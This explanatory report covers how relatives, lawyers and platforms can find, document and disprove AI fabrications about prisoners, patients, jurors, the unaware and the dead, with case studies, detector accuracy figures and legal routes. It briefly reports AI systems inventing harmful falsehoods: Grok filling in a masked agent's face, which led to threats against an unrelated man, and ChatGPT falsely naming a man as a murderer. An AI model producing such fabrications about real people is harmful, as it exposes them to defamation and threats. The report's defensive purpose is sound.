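# Protecting people who cannot promptly contest AI fabrications about themselves

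## Four kinds of people who cannot answer in time

Generative AI programs make pictures, video, speech and text on request, and many of them will depict a real person from one or two photographs. The term "synthetic media" covers both what they produce and genuine recordings altered with them. A deepfake is realistic synthetic video, audio or imagery that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) traces the word to a Reddit user of that name, who in 2017 applied it to pornographic images with other people's faces swapped in.

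Lawmakers have not settled on one definition since. Pennsylvania's criminal statute covers a forged likeness only if it is likely to deceive a reasonable person, while in Tennessee liability depends on whether the person shown gave permission. The European Union's AI Act also covers fakes of objects, places and events. Rothman prefers to define a deepfake as something that appears to be an authentic recording of someone, whatever technology made it and whether or not it fools anybody. None of these definitions covers an accusation that a chatbot invents in plain text, so this report uses the wider term "fabrication" for any false depiction of, or false statement about, a real person that someone produces with AI. The depicted person is the person it shows or describes.

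In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear divides the harm to that person into loss of control over their likeness, damage to their reputation, and shame that can end in ostracism. Goodyear blames the combination of a tool that copies the likeness and a network that spreads the copy, and compares the two to the portable Kodak camera and the mass press of the 1890s.

The depicted person is normally the best defence against that spread. They know at once that the item is false, and they know where they were, who was with them and who might have the unaltered photograph. They also have the strongest motive to send a notice, which is a formal report asking a platform to act on a particular item. Responding early works best, because most people who will ever see a post see it soon after it goes up. An absent person is a depicted person who cannot answer in time because they are cut off, unaware, dead,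 or reachable but without an audience. Their representative is whoever acts for them, whether a relative, a lawyer, an heir or an organisation.

### Cut off

Prisoners, hospital patients, sequestered jurors (whom a judge keeps away from home and the news until the trial ends) and the casts of some television shows all cannot respond publicly for a while. Many also don't know what is being said about them, because nobody tells them.

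On Thursday 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a service at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. That morning the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. The White House then posted the same picture altered to show tears running down her face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The second post came minutes after the first, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reported. Levy Armstrong was still in custody at the time. The alteration also seems to have darkened her face, as a writer in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out.

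She was unusually well placed to reply. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, had been at the arrest and told The Intercept (2026) that she had been "calm, rational, and dignified". His account mattered because Google's watermark detector first flagged the White House image as made with Google's AI tools, then gave different results in later tests. Her husband had also filmed the arrest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that his video runs for more than seven minutes and that she does not appear to cry in it. On Friday morning she recorded an audio message during a call with her husband from jail, and a spokesperson passed it to the Associated Press. By then the altered picture had been up for about a day. A week after the arrest it carried a disclaimer on X. A detainee without a lawyer at the scene, a video of the arrest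 or a spokesperson would have had little more than the jail telephone.

Longer detention gives a fabrication time to resurface. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, people uploaded AI images of him in custody because real ones were lacking, one observer told Euronews (2026). One of them, which put him in white pyjamas on a military cargo plane, drew more than 4.6 million views. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* records that members of its network exposed another, in which soldiers escort him to a plane, hours before the White House released an authentic photograph. Yet in March, with Maduro still in a Brooklyn jail, several Taiwanese news outlets ran a January AI image of him in a solitary cell as if it were real, along with a story that he shouted at night that he was the president. Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’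 image as real* (2026) points out that fact-checkers had exposed that picture soon after it first appeared. Early debunking did not stop the image from returning, even though few prisoners are as famous as Maduro.

A patient may know about a fabrication but be too badly hurt or ill to contest it. Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer, survived the shooting at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, in which gunmen killed 15 people and a bullet grazed his head. AI images soon showed him in make-up among a film crew, supposedly proving that he was a "crisis actor" hired to play a victim. Wong's *'Millimetres from death'* reports that he told reporters he saw the images while staff were wheeling him into surgery to remove bullet fragments. He posted on X that day, 16 December, but only to say that he would not dignify the campaign with a response, as Full Fact's *Fake AI image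 of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* quotes. Someone then took a real hospital photograph from the Israeli embassy's X account and edited out his bandage, so that he seemed to have healed overnight. AAP's *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images* exposed the edit by setting it beside the original. Half a year later, the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion accepted a screenshot of a tweet by Ostrovsky and several fact-checks as *Exhibit 3-006* (2026) and the exhibits after it.

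Television contestants agree to be isolated, and on some programmes this happens at the height of their fame. The casts of *Big Brother* and *Love Island* have no internet access while their episodes air almost in real time, according to Bustle. Players on the BBC's *The Celebrity Traitors* reportedly get no news, social media or phones of their own, and can only occasionally call home, with a chaperone listening. That account, in TV Guide's *The Celebrity Traitors cast have to follow these strict rules while filming* (2026), relies on a retailer's research and deserves some caution. Isolation is also less of a problem when a series is recorded in advance, because the players are home before the public starts talking about them.

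### Unaware

People cannot contest a fabrication they do not know about. The BBC's *Deepfake deception* describes a homemaker in the Indian state of Assam, whom it calls Sanchi, who does not use social media. An Instagram persona named Babydoll Archi had her face. The first uploads dated from May 2021, and by July 2025 the account had 1.4 million followers. Police say that a former boyfriend built it from her private photographs after a falling-out, at first by morphing real pictures and later with AI tools. He had made no statement when the BBC reported his arrest. Sanchi found out only when news outlets began to profile the "influencer" and speculate about a career in American pornography. The account had blocked her family, so they could not have come across it either.

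The fabrication had run for four years without Sanchi's knowledge, but the case moved quickly once the family knew. They complained to the police on the night of 11 July, with printouts but no suspect. The police wrote to Instagram, asked Sanchi whether she recognised the name that came back, and arrested the alleged maker on the evening of 12 July. The officer in charge, Sizal Agarwal, thought earlier action could have kept the account from gaining so much traction.

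Commenters had guessed that Babydoll Archi was AI-generated, and the police had read the speculation, but nobody had suggested that the images were based on a real woman. Meghna Bal, a lawyer, told the BBC that viewers had no incentive to report the account. She also suspected that such cases are under-reported, partly because some targets never learn of them. That seems right, and it skews the evidence, because these targets' cases become public only once they find out.

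### Dead

A dead person can never learn of a fabrication or respond to it, and usually has no legal standing either, because the right to sue for defamation ends at death. Some states let other rights survive, such as New York's right of publicity. A family can speak for a dead person, as Christopher Pelkey's did with an AI video of him at his killer's sentencing in Arizona in 2025, but nobody can ask him whether he agrees with what was said.

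Federal officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security called the shooting self-defence and said he had approached the officers with a handgun. An image then spread on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads that showed agents pinning Pretti down while he gripped what looked like a handgun. A retired US general was among those who shared it. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found Google's AI watermark in the image, along with a kneeling officer who has no head. The genuine videos show a phone in Pretti's hand. His gun was in a holster on his belt, and authenticated footage shows an agent taking it from him. The fabrication therefore changed what Pretti was holding, the fact on which the official justification most depended, and he was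 dead and could not contest it.

Malice may have had little to do with it. Briceño thinks a user may just have asked an AI tool to "enhance" a blurry frame from a bystander's video. People who mourned Pretti also had reason to share enhanced pictures of his death. The Minnesota Star Tribune noted that anyone who calls such a picture fake can seem to be defending the agents.

### Reachable, but without an audience

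People in the last group can speak, know what is going on and could go to court, but they cannot reach a wide audience. On 7 January 2026, also in Minneapolis, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good. Users of X asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to remove the mask from stills of the bystander video, and Grok filled in a face, though software cannot recover features the camera never recorded. In MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, and the result can be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

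Users attached the name "Steve Grove" to the invented face. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thought they had probably found it by running the face through a reverse image search. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports her explanation and what then happened to two men. One of them, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He woke on 8 January to accusations all over his Facebook pages, and threats against him and his family followed. He had spent the previous day at his shop or at home, and he told Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that he had never been to Minnesota. Grove does look something like the man in the pictures, though he pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly denied his appeal, so he lost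 his main means of reply on the day he needed it. He wrote "It's gonna be a long day" on his shop's page, which he could still use.

The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had a newspaper and a newsletter of his own. The paper issued a denial, and its reporters and others identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. Hillis found that this did not stop the calls for a boycott, including from an X account with more than 155,000 followers. Having an audience helps a lot in answering a false claim, but the accusers may not be part of that audience.

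### What a delay costs

Exposure is the share of a post's eventual views that has already happened at a given time. To estimate it, suppose that in every period of length h, the half-life, a post receives half of the views still to come. After one half-life half of them remain, after two a quarter, and after a time t the remaining share is 2^(−t/h). Hence

exposure after time t = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

In a fictional murder trial, a judge sequesters the jury for 12 days. Just afterward, someone posts an AI video in which one juror tells a friend that she has already made up her mind. If h is 12 hours, exposure is 1 − 2^(−3/12), or 16%, after three hours. It is 75% after 24 hours and 94% after 48 hours, which is how long the US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a platform to remove an intimate image after a valid request. The 12 days contain 24 half-lives, so when the juror is released, only about one view in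 17 million is still to come. She can then deny the video, and newspapers may carry her denial, but practically everyone who was going to see the post has already seen it. A representative who acted within three hours could have done so before at least 84% of the views.

The assumed half-life of twelve hours is generous for X. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours in January 2023, and again after 24 hours. The tweets took a median of 79.5 minutes, and a mean of 131.6 minutes, to receive half of their 24-hour views. Twelve hours is about nine times that median and about twice the 90th percentile of 342.1 minutes. Fewer than 4% of the tweets took longer than eleven hours to reach that point.

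Other platforms are slower. Graffius (2021), in *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*, a consultant's compilation, gives half-lives of 19 hours for Instagram and six days for YouTube. These figures are weaker because they count engagement rather than views and some of the underlying studies date from 2010 and 2014. Applying the formula to the half-lives gives the following exposures.

| Half-life | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 12 days |
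|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.5 minutes (median tweet, Pfeffer and colleagues) | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 342.1 minutes (slow tweet, Pfeffer and colleagues) | 31% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 12 hours (assumed) | 16% | 75% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 19 hours (Instagram, Graffius) | 10% | 58% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 6 days (YouTube, Graffius) | 1% | 11% | 21% | 75% |

Only on YouTube would the juror come out with a sizeable part of the audience still ahead of her.

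Real view counts do not follow the formula exactly. Pfeffer and colleagues found that views per second peak, on average, 72 seconds after posting. The typical tweet in their data had about 27% of its first day's views after some 20 minutes, while the formula with the median half-life gives 16%, so the formula probably understates the earliest losses. It can overstate later losses, because some tweets go viral days or months after posting, and the study left those out. Most tweets in the study also had few views, with a median of seven in the first half-hour, and a post from the White House may well behave differently.

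Copying is the larger complication, because each copy gathers views on its own schedule. Suppose a second account reposts the juror's video on day 11 and that copy will eventually draw as many views as the original. When she is released a day later, the copy has had 75% of its views, and an eighth of the combined audience is still to come. A late answer can reach those people if it appears with the copies. Copies can also remain available after the original is gone. In Sanchi's case, after the original account disappeared from public view, the BBC found another on Instagram that seemed to have all of its pictures.

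## Finding the fabrication and showing that it is false

A fabrication can be answered within hours only if somebody finds it within hours, and the absent person rarely does. Someone else usually has to find it, save a copy before it changes or disappears, and show that it is false without help from the person it describes, who would know at once.

### Searching for a face

Software can help find fabrications. YouTube's likeness detection compares faces in new videos with those of people who have enrolled. To enrol, a person agrees to biometric processing, submits a government ID and records a short selfie video, and YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. Rijo (2026) explains in *Likeness detection* that the software turns the selfie into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and scans each new upload once for a match. Possible matches go into a review queue, where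 the enrolled person decides whether to request removal, claim copyright or leave the video up. YouTube's staff then decide on the request and may refuse it, for instance because the video is a parody.

YouTube opened the tool to members of its Partner Program in October 2025 and to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026. From April, celebrities could join through their agencies, even without a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May the company admitted adult "creators" without saying who counts as one, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Will Help You Find Videos Featuring Your AI Clone* (2026). On 8 December, Bell (2026) reported in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* that people need only an account and can enrol in the mobile app.

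YouTube's likeness detection tool began with faces only. In September the company added voice as an extra layer to make the matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). A separate search for imitated singing voices, open to artists and their representatives, began to roll out on 4 December (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). In July TikTok was testing its own likeness tool (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

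For an absent person, the timing of enrolment matters most. YouTube does not scan older videos, so someone who enrols after a fake appears can find only later uploads of it. The sequestered juror would have had to enrol before the trial, and even then the alert would have gone to an account she could not open. But YouTube lets a channel's managers and editors review matches and file complaints for the enrolled person with no further checks, so she could have made a sister a manager or editor before the judge took her phone away.

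### Two hundred false alerts a day

Any system that compares faces sometimes mistakes one person for another, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of comparisons:

false alerts per day = uploads per day × false match rate

People upload an average of more than 20 million videos to YouTube a day, according to the company's post for its twentieth birthday. If the software wrongly matched one upload in 100,000 to an enrolled person's face, that person would get 200 false alerts a day. At 30 seconds each, the juror's sister would spend 100 minutes a day dismissing them. If a fake of her appeared once a month, it would be hidden among 6,000 false alerts.

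YouTube's help page gives no error rate, so the rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration. The US standards institute NIST uses one false match per million as the default setting in its face recognition tests, according to Biometric Update, and that rate would still mean 20 false alerts a day. Getting down to one false alert a week would require a rate of one false match per 140 million comparisons. A stricter setting also misses more true matches. At NIST's default, one company's algorithm failed to match about 1% of genuine pairs of border photographs, and faces in compressed video are usually harder to match.

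The real queue is probably shorter than the formula gives, because many videos contain no face and YouTube tries to show only faces that look altered, though it admits that genuine clips of enrolled people also turn up. If one wrong face in a hundred also had a matching voice, requiring both to match would cut 200 false alerts to two, but it would miss fakes that are silent or dubbed with another voice. Sorting the queue by views would keep those fakes in it and put the videos that do most harm first.

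False matches also hurt uploaders, because since August 2026 an enrolled person's claim can block a video completely. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can contest the claim: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, no AI was used, or the person does not appear in the video. Rijo expects most false matches to fall under the last ground. A representative may file the likeness claim for the enrolled person, and the uploader sees who filed it and whose likeness is at issue.

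### Matching a picture somebody already has

StopNCII, a free service for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatens to share, searches for copies using a fingerprint (or hash), a short code derived from the picture. It computes the fingerprint on the person's own device and sends only that to the participating platforms, which compare it with what their users post. The US Federal Trade Commission points people to the service in advice that Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) reprinted.

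An image fingerprint records the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized or recompressed copy gets almost the same code. PDQ, Meta's published method, gives each picture a 256-bit code. The codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and Meta suggests treating pictures as copies if their codes differ in 31 or fewer. This finds copies very reliably, but a new fake of the same person in another pose has an unrelated code, so the search will miss it. Somebody must also have the picture before the search can begin.

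Neither method would have found Babydoll Archi early. Nobody close to Sanchi had the pictures to fingerprint, and she had no reason to enrol her face anywhere. A face search can find a fake that nobody has reported, but only for people who expected trouble and enrolled.

### The price of enrolling

People who enrol give YouTube a biometric record, and they cannot change their face if the record leaks. YouTube keeps the selfie video, the legal name and the face template for up to three years after the person last signed in, and deletes them sooner if the person turns the feature off. Staff who review a removal request may see a still from the selfie. YouTube needs separate consent to use the template to improve the detection models. Other people lose a little privacy too, because the software has to scan every face in a video, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says it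 discards those scans immediately and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled.

The safeguards against impostors also exclude most absent people. A prisoner usually has no phone on which to record a selfie, and no relative can record one for him. YouTube does not let minors enrol. A dead person cannot enrol, and a template made during their lifetime lasts at most three years after their last sign-in. A prisoner who enrolled before a five-year sentence and cannot log in would also lose his template.

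YouTube could let relatives enrol someone from photographs, but a stalker could do the same and then receive a running list of videos in which the target seems to appear. The man accused of making Babydoll Archi had plenty of photographs of Sanchi. It would be safer to require a court order, proof of guardianship or, for the dead, proof that the applicant is the executor. When an absence is planned, people can enrol themselves beforehand, so nobody needs special authority. A court clerk or television producer knows the date weeks ahead and could offer them the chance to enrol and name a contact, which leaves ample time for a five-day check. This would not work for an arrest, which comes without such warning.

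### Finding it by hand

For most absent people, then, relatives, lawyers and friends have to do the searching. They can search for the person's name together with the event that put them in the news. They can also run reverse image searches on the photographs a forger probably started from, such as a press picture of the arrest or an old profile photo. Searching while logged out, or from an account the forger won't recognize, can reveal accounts that have blocked them, as Babydoll Archi had blocked Sanchi's family. Fact-checkers' sites are also worth checking, because somebody may already have exposed the item, as happened with the picture of Maduro in his cell.

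Fabricated text is harder to find, because when a chatbot falsely tells one user that a prisoner confessed to something, no public post exists. A representative can only ask the main chatbots the likely questions, several times each because the answers vary, and save the responses.

### Saving it before it goes

Posts change and accounts disappear, as happened with the White House picture of Levy Armstrong and the original Babydoll Archi account. A successful removal request can also destroy the representative's evidence. The representative should therefore save the item, then report it immediately.

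The record should include the account name, the full address of the post (not only of the profile), and the times of posting and saving, with the time zone. Screenshots should include the caption, view count and comments, because they show what viewers understood the item to mean. The representative should also download the file, since a screenshot loses any provenance data in it (attached or hidden information about how the file was made).

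The record should include a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, which is a different kind of fingerprint from StopNCII's. This hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it can show later that the saved copy is the one the representative downloaded. Emailing the hash to a lawyer on the same day establishes the date. The representative should keep the downloaded file untouched and work on a duplicate. The weight a court gives these records depends on its rules of evidence, though printouts were enough to start the police investigation in Sanchi's case.

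People continue to see the fabrication while the evidence is being saved. By the previous section's formula, about 1% of the audience sees it in ten minutes if the half-life is twelve hours, and 8% for the median tweet. It makes sense to copy the address, take the screenshot and download the file before sending the notice, and to compute the hash afterwards.

Sexual images of children are an exception. Making a copy can be a crime even for a parent, so the representative should write down the address and time and go to the police or a reporting hotline.

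The evidence that will disprove the item also needs saving, and it may disappear sooner. Jails, hospitals and shops often record over their camera footage within weeks. A written request to keep a particular day's recording takes little time or money.

### Proof without the person

The best proof that an image or video was altered is the original. People needed no expertise to compare Noem's photograph of Levy Armstrong with the White House version, or the Israeli embassy's picture of Ostrovsky with the edited one. Other footage of the same moment is nearly as good, such as the bystanders' videos that show a phone in Pretti's hand. But a fully generated scene has no original, and the juror's video would be such a scene.

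Custody and hospital records are the next to check, because staff make them at the time and for other purposes. If the juror's video seems to show her in a café on the tenth day of the trial, the log kept by the officers guarding her hotel shows that she was not there. The log doesn't help if the forger sets the scene a week before the trial. Some fabrications, including Sanchi's, have no date or place, so these records cannot disprove them. The records can also be hard to get. A hospital will not give a patient's chart to just any friend, and the jail may be run by the government that published the fake.

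Provenance data ranks third. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file. A record that names an AI generator is strong evidence, and a signed original from a camera strengthens the first kind of proof. A missing record is not evidence either way. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that these schemes depend on voluntary adoption and do not help with the many unmarked files already in circulation. Many files also lose the data when they are shared on social media.

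Watermarks, signals that a generator hides in the picture itself, survive copying better but provide less information. Google's detector gave inconsistent results on the Levy Armstrong picture. Even a clear result, like the one for the image of Pretti with a gun, shows only that a Google tool processed the image, not whether it made a harmless enhancement or invented the gun. The representative still needs other evidence to show which part is false.

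Forensic examination comes last because it takes longest and ends in an opinion, but it may be the only method available for a wholly generated video with no date or marks. It is most persuasive when the expert points to something anyone can check, like the headless officer in the Pretti picture. A bare percentage from an automatic detector is much less persuasive.

Looking closely at a video is an unreliable way to tell whether it is fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed some British participants five clips of the actor Tom Cruise, one of them fake, and showed others only genuine clips. Among those warned that at least one clip was a deepfake, only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else. Without a warning, people who saw the fake were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only genuine clips.

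### How far to trust a detector

Detectors do far worse on fakes from social media than on the laboratory collections behind many of their advertised scores. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of real political incidents. The best of 15 detectors from universities and US government programmes reached an AUC of 75% on images and 74% on videos. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 50%. Several commercial tools did very well on images, but all three tested on video were less accurate than a rule that calls every video fake, which is right 81.5% of the time because most of the videos are fake.

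A representative who gets the verdict "fake" needs to know how often the tool wrongly flags genuine recordings. For three of the tools, the published rates let us estimate how many times a "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that an item is fake. The estimate is the share of fakes the tool catches divided by the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. The last column assumes even odds before the verdict.

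| Tool and material | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a fake after a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not, video | 117 of 141 | 19 of 32 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Hive Moderation, video | 48 of 141 | 3 of 32 | 3.6 | 78% |
| Reality Defender, images | 188 of 199 | 4 of 32 | 7.6 | 88% |

A "fake" verdict from the first tool is hardly better than a coin toss. Hive's is more reliable, but Hive missed about two-thirds of the fakes. The paper's text describes Hive's 65.96% error rate as the share of genuine videos it called fake, but no whole number out of 32 gives that figure, while 93 missed fakes out of 141 does. The estimates are rough because each set had only 32 genuine items, and both the tools and the fakes have changed since the tests in September 2025.

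Later results are similar. In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial services typically did best, ahead of general-purpose AI models and most free detectors. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 79%. This is a good reason to distrust any advertised accuracy given without a false-alarm rate. Some detectors ranked the images well but set the cutoff between real and fake in the wrong place, which an ordinary user cannot correct.

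In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the accuracy of one leading detector, LAA-Net, fell from 99% on a standard collection to 69% on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. Detectors do worse on such clips partly because they are trained on old kinds of fakes and partly because ordinary editing misleads them. Subtitles cut another detector's accuracy from 85% to 59%, and comments scrolling across the picture cut it to 45%. In a third detector, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of genuine items labelled fake from 27% to 39%, and heavy brightening raised the share of fakes missed from 22% to 35%. Training on social media material helped.

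*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites similar results from an earlier test on fakes that circulated in 2024. Free detectors lost about half their AUC, enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

A detector's score is therefore a reason to look further and should never be the only evidence. The representative should submit the cleanest copy available, without captions or filters, and also test the detector on a few genuine clips of the same person from the same platform. If it flags those as fake too, its result on the disputed clip is very weak evidence.

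Families can get expert help, though they may have to reach it indirectly. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that passes suspect items to forensic specialists, but it works mainly with journalists and fact-checkers. The simplest route is often to send the saved file, with the original if there is one, to a fact-checker that takes tips from the public, such as Full Fact or AAP. Anyone can also use the Gemini app to check a picture for Google's own watermark.

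### Should a platform have to tell the person?

A platform may learn of a fake long before the family does, from a user's report or from its own software, but the law seldom requires it to tell them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act obliges platforms to act on a valid request, but not to alert people who have not made one. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give its reasons to the user who posted it, but need not tell the depicted person unless they sent the notice.

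EU data protection law offers a better model. An organisation that loses control of personal data must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, whether or not they have complained. Telling someone about a fake of them that thousands of people are watching seems at least as urgent.

The serious objection to warning people like Sanchi is that a platform often doesn't know who is in a picture. It would have to identify every face in every upload, which would require a face database of people who never agreed to be in it. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search for a million people would send out 200 million false alerts a day, some of them showing a stranger's intimate images to the wrong person. Using detector scores to trigger alerts would be no safer, because a notice saying that a genuine video is probably fake would help anyone who wants to deny what it shows.

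A narrower duty avoids most of this. It would apply once a human reviewer has concluded that an item is a fabrication about a real person and the platform already knows who the person is, because the caption names them, a notice identifies them or they have enrolled. The platform would then have to write to that person and to any contact they had named in advance. Facebook already lets users choose someone to look after their account when they die, and the same setting could cover time in prison or hospital.

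Sanchi would still have heard nothing, because nobody at the platform knew her name. Grove would have been warned only if a reviewer had judged, before the threats began, that the unmasked face was invented. The duty fits Levy Armstrong's case best, because posts about her arrest named her, the genuine photograph was already public, and her husband and lawyer could have acted on a message that she could not have read.

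## Who may act for the person, and until when

Levy Armstrong's husband and lawyer could have used such a warning only if the platform accepted that they were acting for her. Some laws let a stranger complain about a fabrication, while others require authority that an unconscious or unaware person cannot give. Choosing a representative gets harder once the person dies, and any claim in court has a deadline.

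### Acting for the living

The EU's Digital Services Act is the most open about who may act. Under Article 16, any individual or organisation may notify a platform of material they consider illegal. The sender gives the item's address, their own name and email address, and a statement that they believe the notice is accurate. They need no connection with the depicted person, so a cousin, a fact-checker or a stranger who recognises the face can file. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the notice must also explain, with enough precision and substance, why the item is illegal. This can be difficult for a stranger, who can describe a picture but often doesn't know whether the person in it agreed to it.

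The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, genuine or AI-made. It allows requests from the person shown or from "an authorized person" acting for them, but doesn't define that term. The representative may sign the request, but it must also state that the depicted person believes in good faith that the image was posted without consent, and someone who doesn't know about the image can't hold that belief. A friend who had found sexual images of Sanchi would have had to tell her before filing a request. Telling her first is probably right anyway, since she might have wanted the police to see the account before it disappeared.

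The TAKE IT DOWN Act's wording makes less sense for a patient in a coma. Platforms have little reason to insist on it, though, because the Act shields them from liability when they remove something in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. The same shield makes it easy to pose as a representative. A US copyright notice must include a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such requirement, and adding one would not burden an honest relative.

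Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers fabrications, because false information about an identifiable person is still personal data. Article 80 allows a person to mandate a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. The Austrian group noyb did this for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. An unconscious person cannot give a mandate, but Article 80 also permits each EU country to let such organisations act without one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a German consumer federation's case against Meta, that these organisations need not identify individual victims. They can act without a mandate only in countries that have taken up the option, and they can never claim compensation this way.

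Lawsuits require firmer authority. A parent can sue for a child, a guardian for an adult who has lost capacity, and an agent under a power of attorney for whoever signed it. Prisoners keep their legal capacity, so a wife cannot sue for her husband merely because he is in prison, and a lawyer has to reach him and get his instructions. When Congress created a civil claim over the disclosure of intimate images in 2022, it let more people act for the victim. A guardian, the estate, a family member or anyone else the court finds suitable may take over the claim if the victim is a minor, incapacitated or dead, but the defendant may not. That exclusion is worth copying, because a former partner may be both the most likely forger and someone who appears to be a suitable representative. The statute may not help much with AI fakes, which were rare when Congress passed it.

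### Checking authority without a signature

A foreseeable absence calls for a document signed beforehand. A durable power of attorney stays valid after the signer loses capacity. Most standard forms deal with banks and hospitals, so it is worth adding a sentence authorizing complaints about online material and access to accounts. For the sequestered juror, a one-page letter naming her sister would be enough for most platforms.

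Where no document exists, American habeas corpus law offers a tested substitute. Habeas petitions challenge unlawful detention, and because people held out of contact often cannot file their own, courts let a "next friend" file for them. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the US Supreme Court required a next friend to show a good reason why the prisoner cannot appear, such as inaccessibility or incapacity, and real dedication to the prisoner's interests. It also suggested that the next friend needs a significant relationship with the prisoner. In 2002, a public defender and a private citizen each tried to file for Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen in military detention without access to a lawyer. A federal appeals court turned both away because neither had an earlier relationship with him. His father then filed, and that petition reached the Supreme Court.

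A platform could check the same points in an afternoon. A jail's online roster or a letter from a hospital ward confirms the absence. A marriage certificate or years of family photographs support the relationship. For a lawyer, the court docket shows whom they represent, and the bar association's directory gives an office number to call back. A guardianship order is stronger proof but takes longer to get, so it suits a lawsuit better than a removal request. If an emergency hearing takes five days and the half-life of views is twelve hours, 99.9% of the views will have happened before the guardian can send a request.

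The amount of proof a representative must give should depend on what they are asking for. Someone who reports a public post gains nothing by lying about who they are, since the platform can examine the post itself. Requests for the uploader's identity, or for data the platform holds about the depicted person, should require more proof, because a stalker would want both. A representative should need a power of attorney or a court order to give up the person's rights by settling a claim or consenting to a fake. YouTube's privacy complaints process already partly follows this approach. It normally requires the affected person to complain, with exceptions for minors, the dead and people who have no access to a computer.

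Relatives can be the wrong people to act for someone. A jailed activist's parents may despise her politics, and a husband may have put the patient in hospital. Anyone the person has named should therefore take priority over next of kin. When the person returns, they should receive copies of everything sent on their behalf and be able to withdraw it.

### Acting for the dead

At common law, nobody can defame the dead, so relatives can sue only if the statement also damages their own reputations. Defenders of the rule argue that a reputation is personal and that historians should not need permission from descendants. These are good reasons to protect biographies, but weaker reasons to protect the image of Alex Pretti holding a gun, which concerned a killing that officials were still defending.

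German law starts from the constitutional protection of human dignity, which does not wholly end at death. In the *Mephisto* case, the adopted son of the actor Gustaf Gründgens sued over a novel by Klaus Mann whose villain resembled him. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1971 that the state must still protect a dead person from degradation, though the need weakens as memory fades. This protection has no fixed term. In 1989, 33 years after the painter Emil Nolde died, the Federal Court of Justice let his foundation act against forged watercolours bearing his signature. The forgeries resemble AI fabrications because they were passed off as his work.

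The German remedies also have gaps. Relatives can get an order to stop a distortion, but not money for the insult to the dead. Even a claim that the person started can lapse. In April 2017 a Cologne court awarded the former chancellor Helmut Kohl one million euros over a book of unauthorised quotations. He died that June, before the judgment became final, and the Federal Court of Justice later confirmed that his widow could not inherit the claim, reasoning that the money was meant to give him satisfaction. For ten years after a death, anyone who publishes a portrait of the person generally needs the consent of the spouse and children, or of the parents if there are none. The *Mephisto* case also shows why people object to strong rights for the dead. The constitutional judges split evenly, so the ban on the novel stood, and no mainstream West German publisher issued a new edition until 1981.

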